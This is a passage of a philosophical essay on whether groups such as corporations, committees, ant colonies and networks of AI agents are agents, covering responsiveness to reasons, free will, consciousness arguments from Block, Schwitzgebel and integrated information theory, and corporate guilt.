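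## Must an agent be able to answer to reasons?

On the enactive theory, a bacterium is a clearer case of an agent than a corporation. But regulators, customers and employees often ask corporations to justify what they do, and sometimes get an answer, while nobody asks this of a bacterium. Some philosophers reserve agency in the full sense for beings with normative competence, the ability to judge and act by reasons. Corporations are a good test of this view because they give reasons for much of what they do, but people have to think of those reasons and write them down.

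### How a vote becomes a corporate act

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), Peter French gave the best-known argument that corporations act for reasons of their own. He starts from the premise that people can be held accountable for an event only if they brought it about by doing something intentionally. So a corporation can be accountable only if it does things intentionally and its acts are more than the acts of particular people inside it.

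French thinks a corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure, makes this possible. It consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority and a set of rules for telling which decisions count as the corporation's. The rules include the policies those decisions must serve.

Suppose a paint company has a plant that leaks solvent into a river, and its policy is to close any plant that exceeds its safety limits. Engineers report the leak and the directors vote to close the plant, one because he lives downstream, another because she wants to embarrass the chief executive, and a third because he always votes with the chair. None of them cares about the policy, but the rules turn their votes into the company's decision, and the company's reason is that the plant was over the limit. French relies on Davidson's idea that one event can have several descriptions. The same event can be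 described as a director raising her hand to embarrass the chief executive and as the company closing a plant to comply with its policy. In French's phrase, the company's structure "subordinates and synthesizes" what various people intend and do.

John Danley objected that such structures don't reflect how companies really make decisions. If the chief executive settled the matter over lunch and the board merely ratified it, the policy may be an excuse for the decision rather than the reason for it. Schäckermann's *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (2006) therefore considers informal decisions as well as formal ones. But the more private deals and unofficial habits we count as part of the structure, the harder it is to tell the company's reasons from those of a few managers.

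Patricia Werhane raised a different problem by imagining a company, Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has everything French requires for corporate intentions, but she denies that this makes it a moral person. It could follow its policies perfectly without ever evaluating whether they were good.

### Three conditions for responsibility

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit set out what else a responsible agent needs. The table applies their three conditions to the paint company.

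| Condition | How the board could meet it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent faces a significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong | It has to decide whether to keep running a plant that leaks | A court has already closed the plant |
| It can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them | It can ask doctors what the solvent does, and vote on whether it would be wrong to carry on | Managers hide the test results and the board has no way of finding out |
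| It has the control to choose by that judgment | If it votes to close the plant, somebody will close it | The plant manager ignores the board and nobody can replace him |

List and Pettit argue that a group can meet the second condition, because a group that can judge whether a plant leaks can use the same procedure to judge whether it ought to close the plant. List adds that many organisations have compliance departments and ethics committees for this purpose. In his version of the condition, reasonable access to the information is enough, so a company that could easily have tested the river but chose not to can't plead ignorance.

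Control is harder to attribute to the company, because the plant manager turns the valve. List and Pettit compare this to a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the manager controls the closure by carrying it out, but the company controls it too, by ensuring that another manager will close the plant if this one won't. This is a good account of large organisations, where people are replaceable. It is less convincing when everything depends on one person, because the company can't replace him if he refuses.

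These conditions are stricter than List's three conditions for being an intentional agent. He thinks many animals meet those three but aren't responsible for their choices, because they can't judge them to be right or wrong. Whether a particular company can make such judgments is an empirical question about how it works.

### Agents we can talk to

Pettit similarly distinguishes non-personal from personal agents. A dog is a non-personal agent, and we discover what it wants by watching how it adjusts to obstacles. A personal agent can also tell us what it thinks and wants, and we can hold it to what it says. Pettit calls such agents "conversable". We detect them in conversation, by asking for their reasons, raising objections, and seeing whether the objections make any difference. A person in this sense needn't be human, and Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups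 are persons too if they impose the discipline of reason on their collective judgments.

Twenty years later, Pettit listed five elements of group agency. The group must be flexible in how it pursues its purposes, and its members must acquiesce in this. They must authorise a voice to speak for the group and construct that voice, which includes keeping it consistent. Finally, the group must be capable of commitment.

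Elsewhere, Pettit explains commitment by the excuses a speaker gives up. If I merely report that I seem to want to help you, and then don't help, I can say I misread my own mind. If I avow the desire, I give up that excuse. If I promise to help, I also give up the excuse that I changed my mind. A company makes this last kind of commitment when it announces that it will repair the plant by March. A new chief executive can't get out of it by saying that his predecessor wanted the repair and he doesn't.

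Conversation can be misleading evidence, however. A company's press office can give excellent reasons that have no effect on how its factory runs, so we have to check whether objections change what the company does as well as what it says.

People and companies also seem to know their own minds in different ways. Someone who asks herself whether she thinks it will rain looks at the sky, while a spokesman who wants to know whether his company considers the plant safe looks at its records, as an outsider would. Pettit could reply that the company makes up its mind in the boardroom, where the directors do look at the plant, and that the spokesman only reports the result. But then the company is most like a person when its members deliberate on its behalf, which raises the question of whether anyone besides the members is deliberating.

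### Do the norms come first?

In *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer objects that List and Pettit leave the capacity to reason out of their basic definition of an agent, then add critical reflection later without explaining how it fits with that definition.

In one of her examples, a hungry man goes to a café he believes is round the corner. His hunger and belief causally explain his movements. But he can also ask whether hunger is a good enough reason to go, when he could cook something healthier at home. If he is an agent in the full sense, his answer must be what moves him. On this view, agency requires a "me" that connects the reasoning with the movement.

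She argues that the same problem arises when a group chooses how to avoid the discursive dilemma. The group can vote on the premises or on the conclusion, and it needs a reason to prefer one procedure. The procedure is a means to the group's ends, so a group agent must already exist to judge whether it suits them. A robot's program, by contrast, makes the robot what it is.

Pauer-Studer considers Christine Korsgaard and Velleman, who both hold that norms constitute agents. Korsgaard compares an agent to a house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but something with no walls or roof isn't a house at all. Likewise, a being that isn't guided by the principles of practical reason isn't an agent. Korsgaard includes Kant's categorical imperative among these principles, hoping to derive morality from agency. Pauer-Studer finds this too ambitious, because people who act wickedly are still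 agents. She prefers Velleman's view that an agent aims to do what makes sense to it, just as belief aims at truth.

Whether an action makes sense depends on who the agent is. A group has a constitution that defines its legal form, organisation and aims. Pauer-Studer thinks these give the group a normative identity. If a company professes respect for its workers and then moves production to a country where it can exploit them, its conduct doesn't make sense in light of what it claims to be. Her real example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch in 1989. The branches competed fiercely and separated in 2000, after which the accounting branch set up its own consulting business. Competing with itself was an unintelligible way for the firm to pursue commercial success.

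A group can be intelligible without answering to anybody else, though. A company openly devoted to ruthless profit is intelligible when it exploits its workers. Pauer-Studer replies that companies operate among other people and have to justify themselves in public, which pushes them to adopt ethical codes that they must then live up to. That pressure is real for companies that need a good reputation, but some don't need one.

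Pauer-Studer's argument that the agent must exist before its procedure is also questionable, because the founders can choose the procedure. A child acquires habits of reasoning from her parents long before she can assess them, and a company might start with its founders' rules and later become able to revise them. List and Pettit can also defend keeping the two levels apart. Their basic definition covers a cat that stalks a bird, whereas Pauer-Studer has to say that the cat isn't an agent in the full sense. But her account explains better than theirs why we judge a university and a cartel by such different standards.

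### Rational unity in a group and in a life

Rovane also thinks that agency depends on a commitment to norms, but many find it startling how she applies this to human beings. She holds that there is an agent wherever there is a rational point of view, meaning a set of thoughts that together serve as the basis for deliberation. This deliberation aims to meet the requirements that define individual rationality, for instance by removing contradictions.

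This conflicts with another part of List and Pettit's view. They regard corporations as artificial persons and human beings as the only natural ones. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, argues that they can't hold on to this while also being realists about group agents. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If a group is really an agent, it has achieved the kind of rational unity that defines an individual agent.
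2. The thoughts that make up its point of view occur in several human lives, so an agent's boundaries needn't be those of a human being.
3. Rational unity must therefore come from effort and will, and not from biology.
4. The same is true within a human life, which may contain one unified agent or several smaller ones.

People who form a group agent also tend to lose some unity in their own lives. For example, a doctor might sit on a hospital's management board. In meetings she reasons from the hospital's aims and budget, and concludes that it shouldn't buy an expensive drug. At home she thinks as a doctor and concludes that her patients should have it. List and Pettit can describe her as one person with two roles. On Rovane's view, some of the thoughts in her head belong to the hospital's point of view, and the rest make up a point of view smaller than a whole human being. Her two conclusions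 are therefore a disagreement between two agents rather than a contradiction.

Rovane contrasts such cases with the politics that Rousseau and Rawls imagined, in which citizens decide together but remain separate agents, each with their own point of view. She puts List and Pettit's picture of political groups in the same class. If she is right, a group whose members deliberate separately and only combine the results doesn't yet have the unity of a group agent.

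If a human being has no unity until someone works for it, there seems to be nobody to do the work. Rovane could answer that unity grows gradually, as some thoughts come to include a commitment to fitting the others together. But List and Pettit can point out that human beings start with a great advantage. A woman has one body, so she can't both take a job in Paris and stay in Rome, and this forces her to reconcile her plans. A hospital has a unified plan only if people organise it to have one. We can therefore call human beings natural persons in the sense that they usually become unified without anyone designing them, but this doesn't support the claim that every human being is exactly one agent.

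### Values that come from someone else

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that effort and organisation are enough for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue against the moral responsibility of robots even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires, and List reads the paper as opposing the responsibility of collective agents as well. Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, contains an argument about collectives that Mäkelä first made in 2007. It turns on autonomy, in the sense of governing oneself:

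1. People create a collective agent to serve a purpose of theirs, and this purpose becomes the core of its values.
2. They also choose its decision procedure, which is all it has by way of critical reflection.
3. It can act only through its members' intentional acts, and they keep control of those acts.
4. An agent that doesn't control its own values, reflection or actions isn't autonomous, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible.

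List and Pettit emphasise that a group can hold views that its members reject. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the members designed the group to have this independence. People set up a court to follow its rules even when most of the judges dislike the result, so a court that does this is doing what they wanted.

Robots need a separate argument, because once switched on they can act without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä borrow one from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has other interests and, after years of reflection, is happy with her life. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of it on reflection just as Ann does, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, and therefore that autonomy depends on history as well as on present capacities.

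Mele calls an attitude compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't bring about that inability herself. He extends the idea to a being that a devil creates with its values already fixed. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position. A robot can learn, but without an initial goal, such as a reward to maximise, it would do nothing. Its engineers choose that goal, and the robot can't get rid of it.

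This argument may apply to human beings too, since evolution gave us a fear of pain and a desire for company that most of us can't shed. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the kind of process that formed an agent matters, not whether something outside the agent determined its character. But they also accept that compulsion doesn't require an agent who compels, so they can't distinguish evolution from engineering just by pointing out that engineers have intentions. Their best reply is probably that people can revise most of what they value. They describe a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about it and ends up as a peace activist.

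Companies sometimes change this much too. Nokia began as a pulp mill and later made telephones. The history argument is therefore weaker against a corporation than against a robot with a fixed goal, and the case against the corporation has to rest mainly on the argument from members' control. The first premise of that argument fits a new firm better than an old one. Someone who joins a century-old company didn't choose its purpose or procedures and may be unable to change them. The members as a whole could perhaps change them, but only through the company's own procedures. List also observes that parents do much to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a distinct agent whose conduct is normally not the parents' responsibility.

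The members' control also doesn't imply that they bear all the responsibility. List thinks they are responsible to the extent that they carried out the group's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. He denies that these shares must always add up to full responsibility for what the group did, and any remaining gap matters for law and liability.

### Do only the members grasp reasons?

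Suppose a resident writes to the paint company about the leak. People at the company read her letter, understand why poisoning a river is wrong, and persuade the board to close the plant. A critic can say that the company responded to her reason only because its members did.

List replies to this objection that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, as long as it does. He thinks being conversable, like being an agent, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. So the company's dependence on its members is no obstacle in itself. But the company may still do nothing beyond what they do, and in this case the members' grasp of the reason seems to explain everything.

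When the three workers gave up their pay rise for a safety device, their votes approved three premises, although no worker accepted all three. If an inspector asks why the company is buying the device, it can cite those premises. List could say that the company has a reason that belongs to no member. A critic will object that a justification nobody accepts is a poor example of grasping reasons. But each worker can follow the argument, see which premises the group has endorsed and correct the company if it departs from them. So the company can be answerable for its reasoning even though that reasoning convinces none of its members.

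### Can a corporation act freely?

In a 2014 paper on the free will of corporations, Kendy Hess responded to the objection that corporations are only puppets controlled by their members. On her account, a corporation has commitments about what is true and what is worth pursuing, and these guide what people do at work even if they don't share them. A corporation acts freely when it acts from its own commitments and through its own mechanism for responding to reasons, meaning one that would lead it to act differently if there were good enough reason to. The paint company has such a mechanism if it would have kept the plant open had the tests been clean. A shell company that does whatever its owner tells it has no such mechanism of its own.

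Her account also helps with Hakli and Mäkelä's first premise, because a company can acquire commitments that nobody chose for it. Tight deadlines, a bonus for early delivery and a habit of promoting people who don't complain may together lead a firm to put speed before safety. Its managers may be shocked when an accident reveals this. To be autonomous, however, the firm must also be able to notice the commitment and revise it.

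In *Do Group Agents Have Free Will?*, List (2024) argues that groups can have free will both in a compatibilist sense, which is consistent with determinism, and in a recognisably libertarian one, which includes the possibility of doing otherwise. He writes that few philosophers have discussed the free will of groups in depth, and names Hess as a notable exception.

His earlier work on human freedom suggests how this could be true. He argues that even if physics fixes what every particle in a person's body will do, more than one action may be open to her as an agent, because her beliefs and goals don't determine a single outcome. On this view, each director's loyalties and debts might settle the board's vote in advance, while the company's safety policy, budget and mixed test results were compatible with either decision.

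A critic may suspect that the second option is open only because this description leaves out so much. Tomorrow's weather is also open if we describe today's only roughly, but that doesn't make the weather free. List can answer that freedom also requires goals and control, which the weather lacks. But corporate free will then depends on whether the company is an agent with attitudes of its own, so it can't be used to prove that the company is one. His answer also doesn't address Hakli and Mäkelä's worry, because even if Beth could have chosen to stay at home, she may still have acted on values that weren't hers.

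### Who can be asked to explain themselves

Jack and Sue can each be asked to explain themselves. They also answer to one another, since, as Gilbert points out, Sue may rebuke Jack. If a warden asks why they have left the path, one of them can reply for both. But the pair has no procedure for judging its reasons and no commitments that outlast the walk, so on this theory it isn't an agent in addition to Jack and Sue.

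A voting committee's status depends on how it votes. If it votes only on conclusions, it has no agreed grounds to offer for its decisions. If it settles premises, publishes its reasoning and reopens a question when it hears a good objection, it meets Pettit's test fairly well. Rovane would still want to know whether its members deliberate from a common point of view or just add up their conclusions.

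The ant colony, the best candidate under the enactive theory, fails this test completely. We can change what it does by moving its food but not by giving it a reason. At most it is a non-personal agent.

Corporations are the strongest candidates of the five, but not all of them qualify. A corporation comes close to what List and Pettit require if it investigates complaints, can reverse its decisions and keeps its promises when its managers change. One whose ethics committee only writes press releases doesn't. Hakli and Mäkelä would deny that either kind of corporation is responsible in its own right, and other critics would add that a corporation can't feel guilt.

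A network of AI agents may give fluent reasons for what it does, but this is weak evidence that it can answer to reasons, just as a press office's statements are weak evidence that its organization can. The network as a whole would have to change its conduct in response to objections and keep its commitments when individual programs are replaced. List sees no barrier in principle to an artificial system doing this, although without human members it would need another way to respond to reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä would still object that its engineers gave it its goals.

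## Does an agent have to be conscious?

Critics who object that a corporation can't feel guilt sometimes have a broader objection in mind. They think that something without feelings has no mind at all, so it can't believe or intend anything either. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent must have genuine beliefs and intentions.
2. Only a being with phenomenal consciousness can have genuine beliefs and intentions.
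3. No group has phenomenal consciousness.

It follows that no group is an agent. Enactivists reject the first premise because they count bacteria as agents. Most others in the debate accept it and disagree about the other two.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) follows David Chalmers in distinguishing awareness from phenomenal consciousness, the experience of what it is like to be someone. An agent is aware of something if it has the information and can use and report it. List thinks groups can literally be aware of things in this sense, as when the FBI knows certain facts about a case. He compares a university on holiday to a sleeping person, because an emergency such as a scandal can wake it up. But the argument against group agents concerns only experience, and we could explain everything about how a creature gathers and uses information without explaining why it hurts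 to be stung.

Many people find it obvious that groups are not conscious. List cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants were much more willing to say that a group intends something than that it feels something. But a later study by Bryce Huebner and two colleagues suggests that this intuition varies somewhat between cultures, so it is weak evidence that groups lack consciousness.

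### A nation that imitates a brain

The best-known example of a group that might have feelings was an attack on functionalism. In 1978 Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, considered a simple version of the view, on which each mental state is a state in a "machine table". For every combination of state and input, such a table gives the machine's output and its next state. His example is a machine that sells a Coke for a dime:

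| | It receives a nickel (5 cents) | It receives a dime (10 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Gives nothing and goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke and stays in state 1 |
| State 2 | Gives a Coke and goes to state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the states are made of. Suppose a far longer table describes you. Block imagines that the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a radio and one entry from your table. Satellites display a letter for the current state. If the letter is G and a particular signal arrives from the sense organs of an artificial body, the citizen whose entry covers that case sends a signal to the body's muscles and changes the letter to M. For an hour, the nation follows your table and the body behaves just as you would.

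If functionalism is true, a nation with the same functional organisation as a person in pain must be in pain too, whatever its citizens feel. Block doubts that such a nation would have any conscious experience. If he is right, something could have that organisation and feel nothing, so functionalists ascribe minds too freely.

One objection is that it is just as hard to see how brain tissue could feel pain. Block answers that we know from our own case that it can. We have no such evidence about the nation. Its screams and winces don't count as evidence, because the system was designed to imitate human behaviour.

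*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) discusses a different objection, raised by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that the table would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people (a 1 followed by 30 million zeros). Block's argument only requires the system to be possible in principle, but we have little reason to trust our intuitions about a crowd of that size.

Sydney Shoemaker denied that such a case is possible even in principle. In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, he defends an earlier argument, which is roughly this. If a state without any feeling could do everything that pain does, it would also make its owner believe that she was in pain. None of us could then tell by introspection that our own pains are felt.

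Block's example is weaker evidence about real groups than it seems. His citizens follow entries in a table without knowing what they are computing, and no company or country works like that. His point about imitation doesn't apply to countries either, since nobody designed them to behave like people. And a functionalist who agreed with Block about pain could still define beliefs and intentions entirely by what they do.

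### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists hold that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised, and not because of an immaterial soul. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that they should extend this view to some groups:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being doesn't need to be very intelligent.
2. Aliens who behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. For example, a squid-like creature might think with a thousand detachable limbs that exchange light signals, and a mammoth-like creature might have ten million interacting insects in place of neurons. So a conscious being could be scattered in space or composed of other animals.
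3. Brains must therefore produce consciousness because of some general feature of their organisation, and the United States seems to have every feature that materialists usually mention.

He lists the following features:

- It exchanges huge amounts of information. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The United States has about 300 million people with 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one in 300 of these cells is responding to something that people have made or done, that also makes 100 trillion connections.
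- It pursues goals and responds to threats. It invaded Iraq, and its army marches round mountains instead of into them.
- It monitors and represents itself. The Census Bureau counts its people, and the State Department announces its positions.
- It communicates with other countries, for example by threatening them or making peace.
- It maintains itself through farmers, doctors, soldiers and many others.
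- It has a long history of interaction with the world, which could give its representations their meaning.

The numerical comparison relies on a generous notion of communication. A wall stimulates millions of cells in a visitor's eyes, but this is hardly communication between the visitor and the person who painted it years ago. Schwitzgebel replies that neurons also ignore much of what they receive. He agrees that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, because a very large download wouldn't be conscious. His argument depends more on the other features.

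Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness requires groups of neurons to fire in very precise synchrony, which people can't match by talking. Schwitzgebel answers that this requirement would exclude aliens who thought slowly but otherwise behaved like us. Dennett objected that calling the United States conscious is more misleading than false, because the country is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we can call it conscious without assuming that its anger feels like ours.

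Chalmers raised, without endorsing it, the possibility that the country's abilities come mostly from the intelligence of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. We would hesitate to call a robot conscious if two people sat inside it and discussed what it should do. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also lie within one part of its brain, which passes on the result. This is a fair answer if Chalmers's point is that a conscious being's abilities can't come mostly from its individual parts. But each person in the robot could probably run it alone, which a rabbit's visual system can't do for the rabbit.

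Materialists can also escape the conclusion by restricting what counts as conscious. They could say that nobody is conscious, but few will go that far. They could say that consciousness requires language, but this excludes dogs and babies, and the United States seems to use language too. Or they could say that it requires neurons, but then they need to explain why no other material would do.

Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether his argument gives us reason to believe that the United States is conscious or only challenges materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes it. The argument doesn't depend on whether we can explain everything the country does by what its people do, since a thing can exist even if it is reducible to something else.

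Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States Is Probably Conscious*, proposes that a group can't be conscious if it has conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that this principle may not exclude existing groups. He also finds it ad hoc, and thinks it odd that a group's consciousness should depend on details of its members' internal workings.

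### How well integrated is a group?

List agrees that the United States is an agent and that it does the things Schwitzgebel describes. But he thinks we can't tell whether it has experiences without a principle that connects experience with how a system works. He reviews several, and they have different implications for groups:

| What experience depends on | Could a group have it? | Main difficulty |
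|---|---|---|
| Being an agent of any kind | Yes | Simple robots would have experiences too |
| Thinking about one's own mental states | Yes, if it can represent its own beliefs | Most animals would have none |
| A living brain | No | It doesn't explain what is special about brains |
| A "global workspace", which collects information from specialised parts and makes it available to all of them | Yes, if it is organised this way | It may explain awareness but not experience |
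| Integrated information | Probably very little | Some simple systems would also have a lot |

List finds the last of these the most promising. It comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to this theory, a system's level of consciousness depends on how much its parts affect one another, measured by a number called Φ ("phi"). Tononi and his colleagues have defined Φ in several ways. List uses a simplified version from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who rejects the theory.

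Take two switches, each of which moves every second to the position the other has just had. To measure their integration, we divide the system in two, set one part at random and ask how uncertain this makes the next state of the other. If we set the right-hand switch at random, the left-hand switch's next position is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true the other way round. So

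Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits,

where EI(A→B) is the uncertainty in B that comes from setting A at random. We can divide a larger system in many ways, so we look for its weakest point, the division at which the parts affect each other least relative to the size of the smaller part. Φ is the total at that division.

Two of these pairs, placed side by side but not connected, form a system with twice as many switches, each as active as before, but neither pair affects the other. If we divide the system between the pairs, the total is zero, so Φ is zero for the four switches together. A large and active system can therefore have a very low Φ if it can be divided into two parts that barely affect each other.

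List gives three reasons to expect low scores for groups:

- A large organisation usually consists of departments that depend much more on their own staff than on one another.
- Even in a board of directors, if some members started acting at random, the others would continue to behave fairly sensibly.
- People do most of the thinking in their own heads, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount.

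The point about boards is less convincing than the others, because what a director does next can depend heavily on what her colleagues have just said. The conclusion is still plausible if we treat neurons as the parts of the system, because dividing a board between two directors cuts off only what they see, hear and say, while dividing a brain cuts a huge number of connections. But this is an informed guess, since List doesn't calculate Φ for a company or a mouse, and he accepts that doing so is very difficult for anything complex.

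Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness, and its neurons are less integrated. In a conscious person, a magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a complex response that spreads widely. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

Aaronson described a system that only does routine arithmetic and yet has a very high Φ. List replies that his own argument only needs a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. This answers Aaronson, but not someone who thinks Φ is unrelated to consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published an experiment that compared predictions from integrated information theory and global workspace theory. The results supported some predictions of each theory but conflicted with central claims of both.

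### Can a conscious being have conscious parts?

Integrated information theory also includes an "exclusion postulate" that would rule out most groups, however high their Φ. When one integrated system is inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A company's employees almost certainly have a higher Φ than the company, so under this rule they are conscious and the company isn't.

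Hilary Putnam had earlier proposed a similar rule so that functionalists wouldn't have to say that a swarm of bees feels pain. Under his rule, nothing can feel pain if it is made of parts that can each feel pain. Block replies with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, which together behave exactly like ordinary matter. If you ate food made of this matter for a few years, your body would eventually be made of it too. Your brain would work as it always had, and it is hard to believe that you would stop feeling pain, as Putnam's rule implies.

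Schwitzgebel objects that Tononi's version makes consciousness depend on distant events. Suppose a country holds an enormous election that integrates more and more information as people vote. At some point, one more postal ballot would raise the country's Φ above that of its voters. They would all lose consciousness at once, although they would talk and behave as before.

The rule is therefore too strange to settle the question on its own. The case against group consciousness rests mainly on how loosely people are connected, so it is only as strong as the theory that consciousness depends on integration. The premise that no group is conscious is probably true of companies and courts, but nobody has established it.

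### Does belief depend on experience?

Even if groups have no experiences, they may still have beliefs. Searle, who thought that belief and consciousness can't be separated, argued roughly as follows:

1. A belief or desire always presents its object in a particular way. Someone can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, if she doesn't know that they are the same thing.
2. An outside description of her behaviour and her neurons doesn't determine which of these she wants.
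3. Only the way things consciously seem to her can determine it.
4. So a state that could never become conscious isn't a genuine belief or desire.

This allows that a sleeping person can have beliefs, since she could become conscious of them. Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel have defended a related view, that the mind's ability to think about anything comes from conscious experience.

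Functionalists reply that a belief's role determines how it presents its object. Suppose a company's records list one supplier under two names, and the company has banned purchases under one of those names because of late deliveries. It will cancel orders under that name and place new ones under the other until a clerk notices and merges the entries. The difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O is of the same kind, and we can explain the company's case without supposing that it has experiences.

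Searle could answer that the records mean something only because clerks understand them. Tuomela likewise said that groups have only "derived" intentionality, meaning that their attitudes get their content from the attitudes of individuals. Fred Dretske similarly objected to Schwitzgebel that the representations of the United States depend on conscious people, just as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of their country.

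This reply shows that a thermometer is a poor comparison. But it doesn't show that the company, and not just its clerks, understands the records. For a functionalist, using the records in the right way is enough for understanding. Searle would say that the company can use them that way without understanding anything, and further facts about the company won't settle this disagreement.

List's more practical argument is that including consciousness in the definition of agency would make the definition less useful to scientists, who explain what firms do without asking what firms feel. Tollefsen also points out that such a definition excludes groups from the start. These are good reasons for economists to use the broader definition, but they won't persuade someone who thinks that real beliefs are conscious by nature. She can still accept that groups have states that function like beliefs, and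 she will then make the same predictions about companies as List. Their disagreement matters more when a company has done something wrong.

### Can a corporation feel guilty?

P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment and guilt. Some of his followers conclude that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt itself. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess accept this for the sake of argument in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), and reply that some corporations are capable of what matters in guilt:

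1. Guilt is important to moral agency because of what it does. It registers that one has done wrong, keeps the wrong in mind, and moves one to apologise, make amends and change.
2. A corporation can have a state that does all of this.
3. So it can have what moral agency requires, even if it has no feelings.

Suppose the paint company from the last section has poisoned the river. Its board admits the fault, pays the people downstream, and keeps discussing the problem until the plant is safe. If it does this only while journalists are watching, its remorse is fake. If it continues at real expense when nobody outside is watching, it acts much like a person who feels guilty.

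Critics will object that guilt is supposed to be painful. Someone who apologised and paid compensation without feeling bad would seem to be missing something. Björnsson and Hess can answer that guilt has to be unpleasant because this makes people attend to the wrong and try to put it right. If a company's procedures achieve the same result, the lack of pain doesn't change how the company acts. It may still matter to the victims, who often want the wrongdoer to feel bad about what it has done.

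Matthew Baddorf argued against corporate responsibility in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Collective Mentality, and Collective Moral Responsibility* (2017). He holds that anything with a mind must be conscious, for reasons like those of Horgan and Kriegel. He also has a moral argument, which draws on David Shoemaker, a different philosopher from Sydney Shoemaker. David Shoemaker distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. A person is answerable if we can ask her to justify her judgments, and accountable if we can properly be angry with her for how she treated someone. The argument runs roughly like this:

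1. To be accountable, an agent must be able to take other people's feelings seriously.
2. This takes empathy, and not only information about those feelings.
3. Only a conscious being can have empathy.
4. Groups aren't conscious, so they aren't accountable.

A company that treats injuries purely as costs illustrates Baddorf's point. It has accurate information about the harm but seems not to understand why the harm matters. But companies also employ people who do understand this, which is a problem for Baddorf. If a safety officer visits the injured, is horrified, and has the authority to stop production, the company's decision depends on her empathy.

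In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), Stephanie Collins agrees with the critics that an agent can't be blameworthy unless it can be aware of itself as a wrongdoer. But she argues that a company's members are parts of it, and that under certain conditions a member's awareness of the company's wrong is also the company's awareness. In the same way, a person digests her lunch because her stomach does.

This may be less plausible for feelings than for digestion. If the safety officer feels sick with guilt over what the company did, she has a conscious experience, but it doesn't follow that the company has one. Collins's proposal could explain how a company comes to act on a real appreciation of the harm it has done. But it doesn't give the company an experience in addition to hers, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks the wrongdoer itself must suffer.

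### The five cases if agents must be conscious

Jack and Sue are each conscious, but nothing suggests that the pair has any experience beyond theirs. Even Stapleton and Froese, who thought that two people could share a perspective, didn't think that the pair had one of its own. Nothing suggests that the voting committee is conscious either. However consistent its judgments are, they come from three people who influence one another only by talking and voting.

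The ant colony is harder to judge because nobody knows whether ants have experiences. If they do, and an ant has a higher Φ than its colony, the exclusion postulate implies that the colony isn't conscious. Even if they don't, a colony is much less integrated than Schwitzgebel's mammoth-like aliens. The insects inside the aliens' heads respond to one another's nerve impulses, whereas an ant scout may have to lead her nestmates to a new site one at a time.

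A corporation can be aware of facts and may have something that functions like guilt, but according to integrated information theory it has almost no conscious experience. It would have a stronger claim to consciousness under global workspace theory if its departments sent their findings to a central body that passed them on to the whole firm. So even people who agree that agents must be conscious could disagree about whether corporations are agents.

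The agents in an AI network may not be conscious, and if they aren't, the exclusion postulate wouldn't rule out consciousness in the network. But Φ measures a physical system, so the network's Φ would depend on its chips and cables, not on how well its programs cooperate. Anything the network wrote about its feelings would be weak evidence either way, because its programs may have learned to write as people do. If so, Block's point about imitation would apply to them as it does to his nation.

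## Are networks of AI agents collective agents?

The theories of agency have so far given only conditional answers about networks of AI agents, because the answer depends heavily on how a particular network works. There are now real networks to examine. List also suggests that artificial and collective agents are closely related, because a collective agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic hardware. He borrows Rohit Parikh's idea of "social software", which covers procedures such as voting systems that work like programs but that people carry out.

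A set of AI agents isn't necessarily a further agent. A hundred driverless cars may each be an agent, but having electronic parts doesn't make the traffic they form an agent too.

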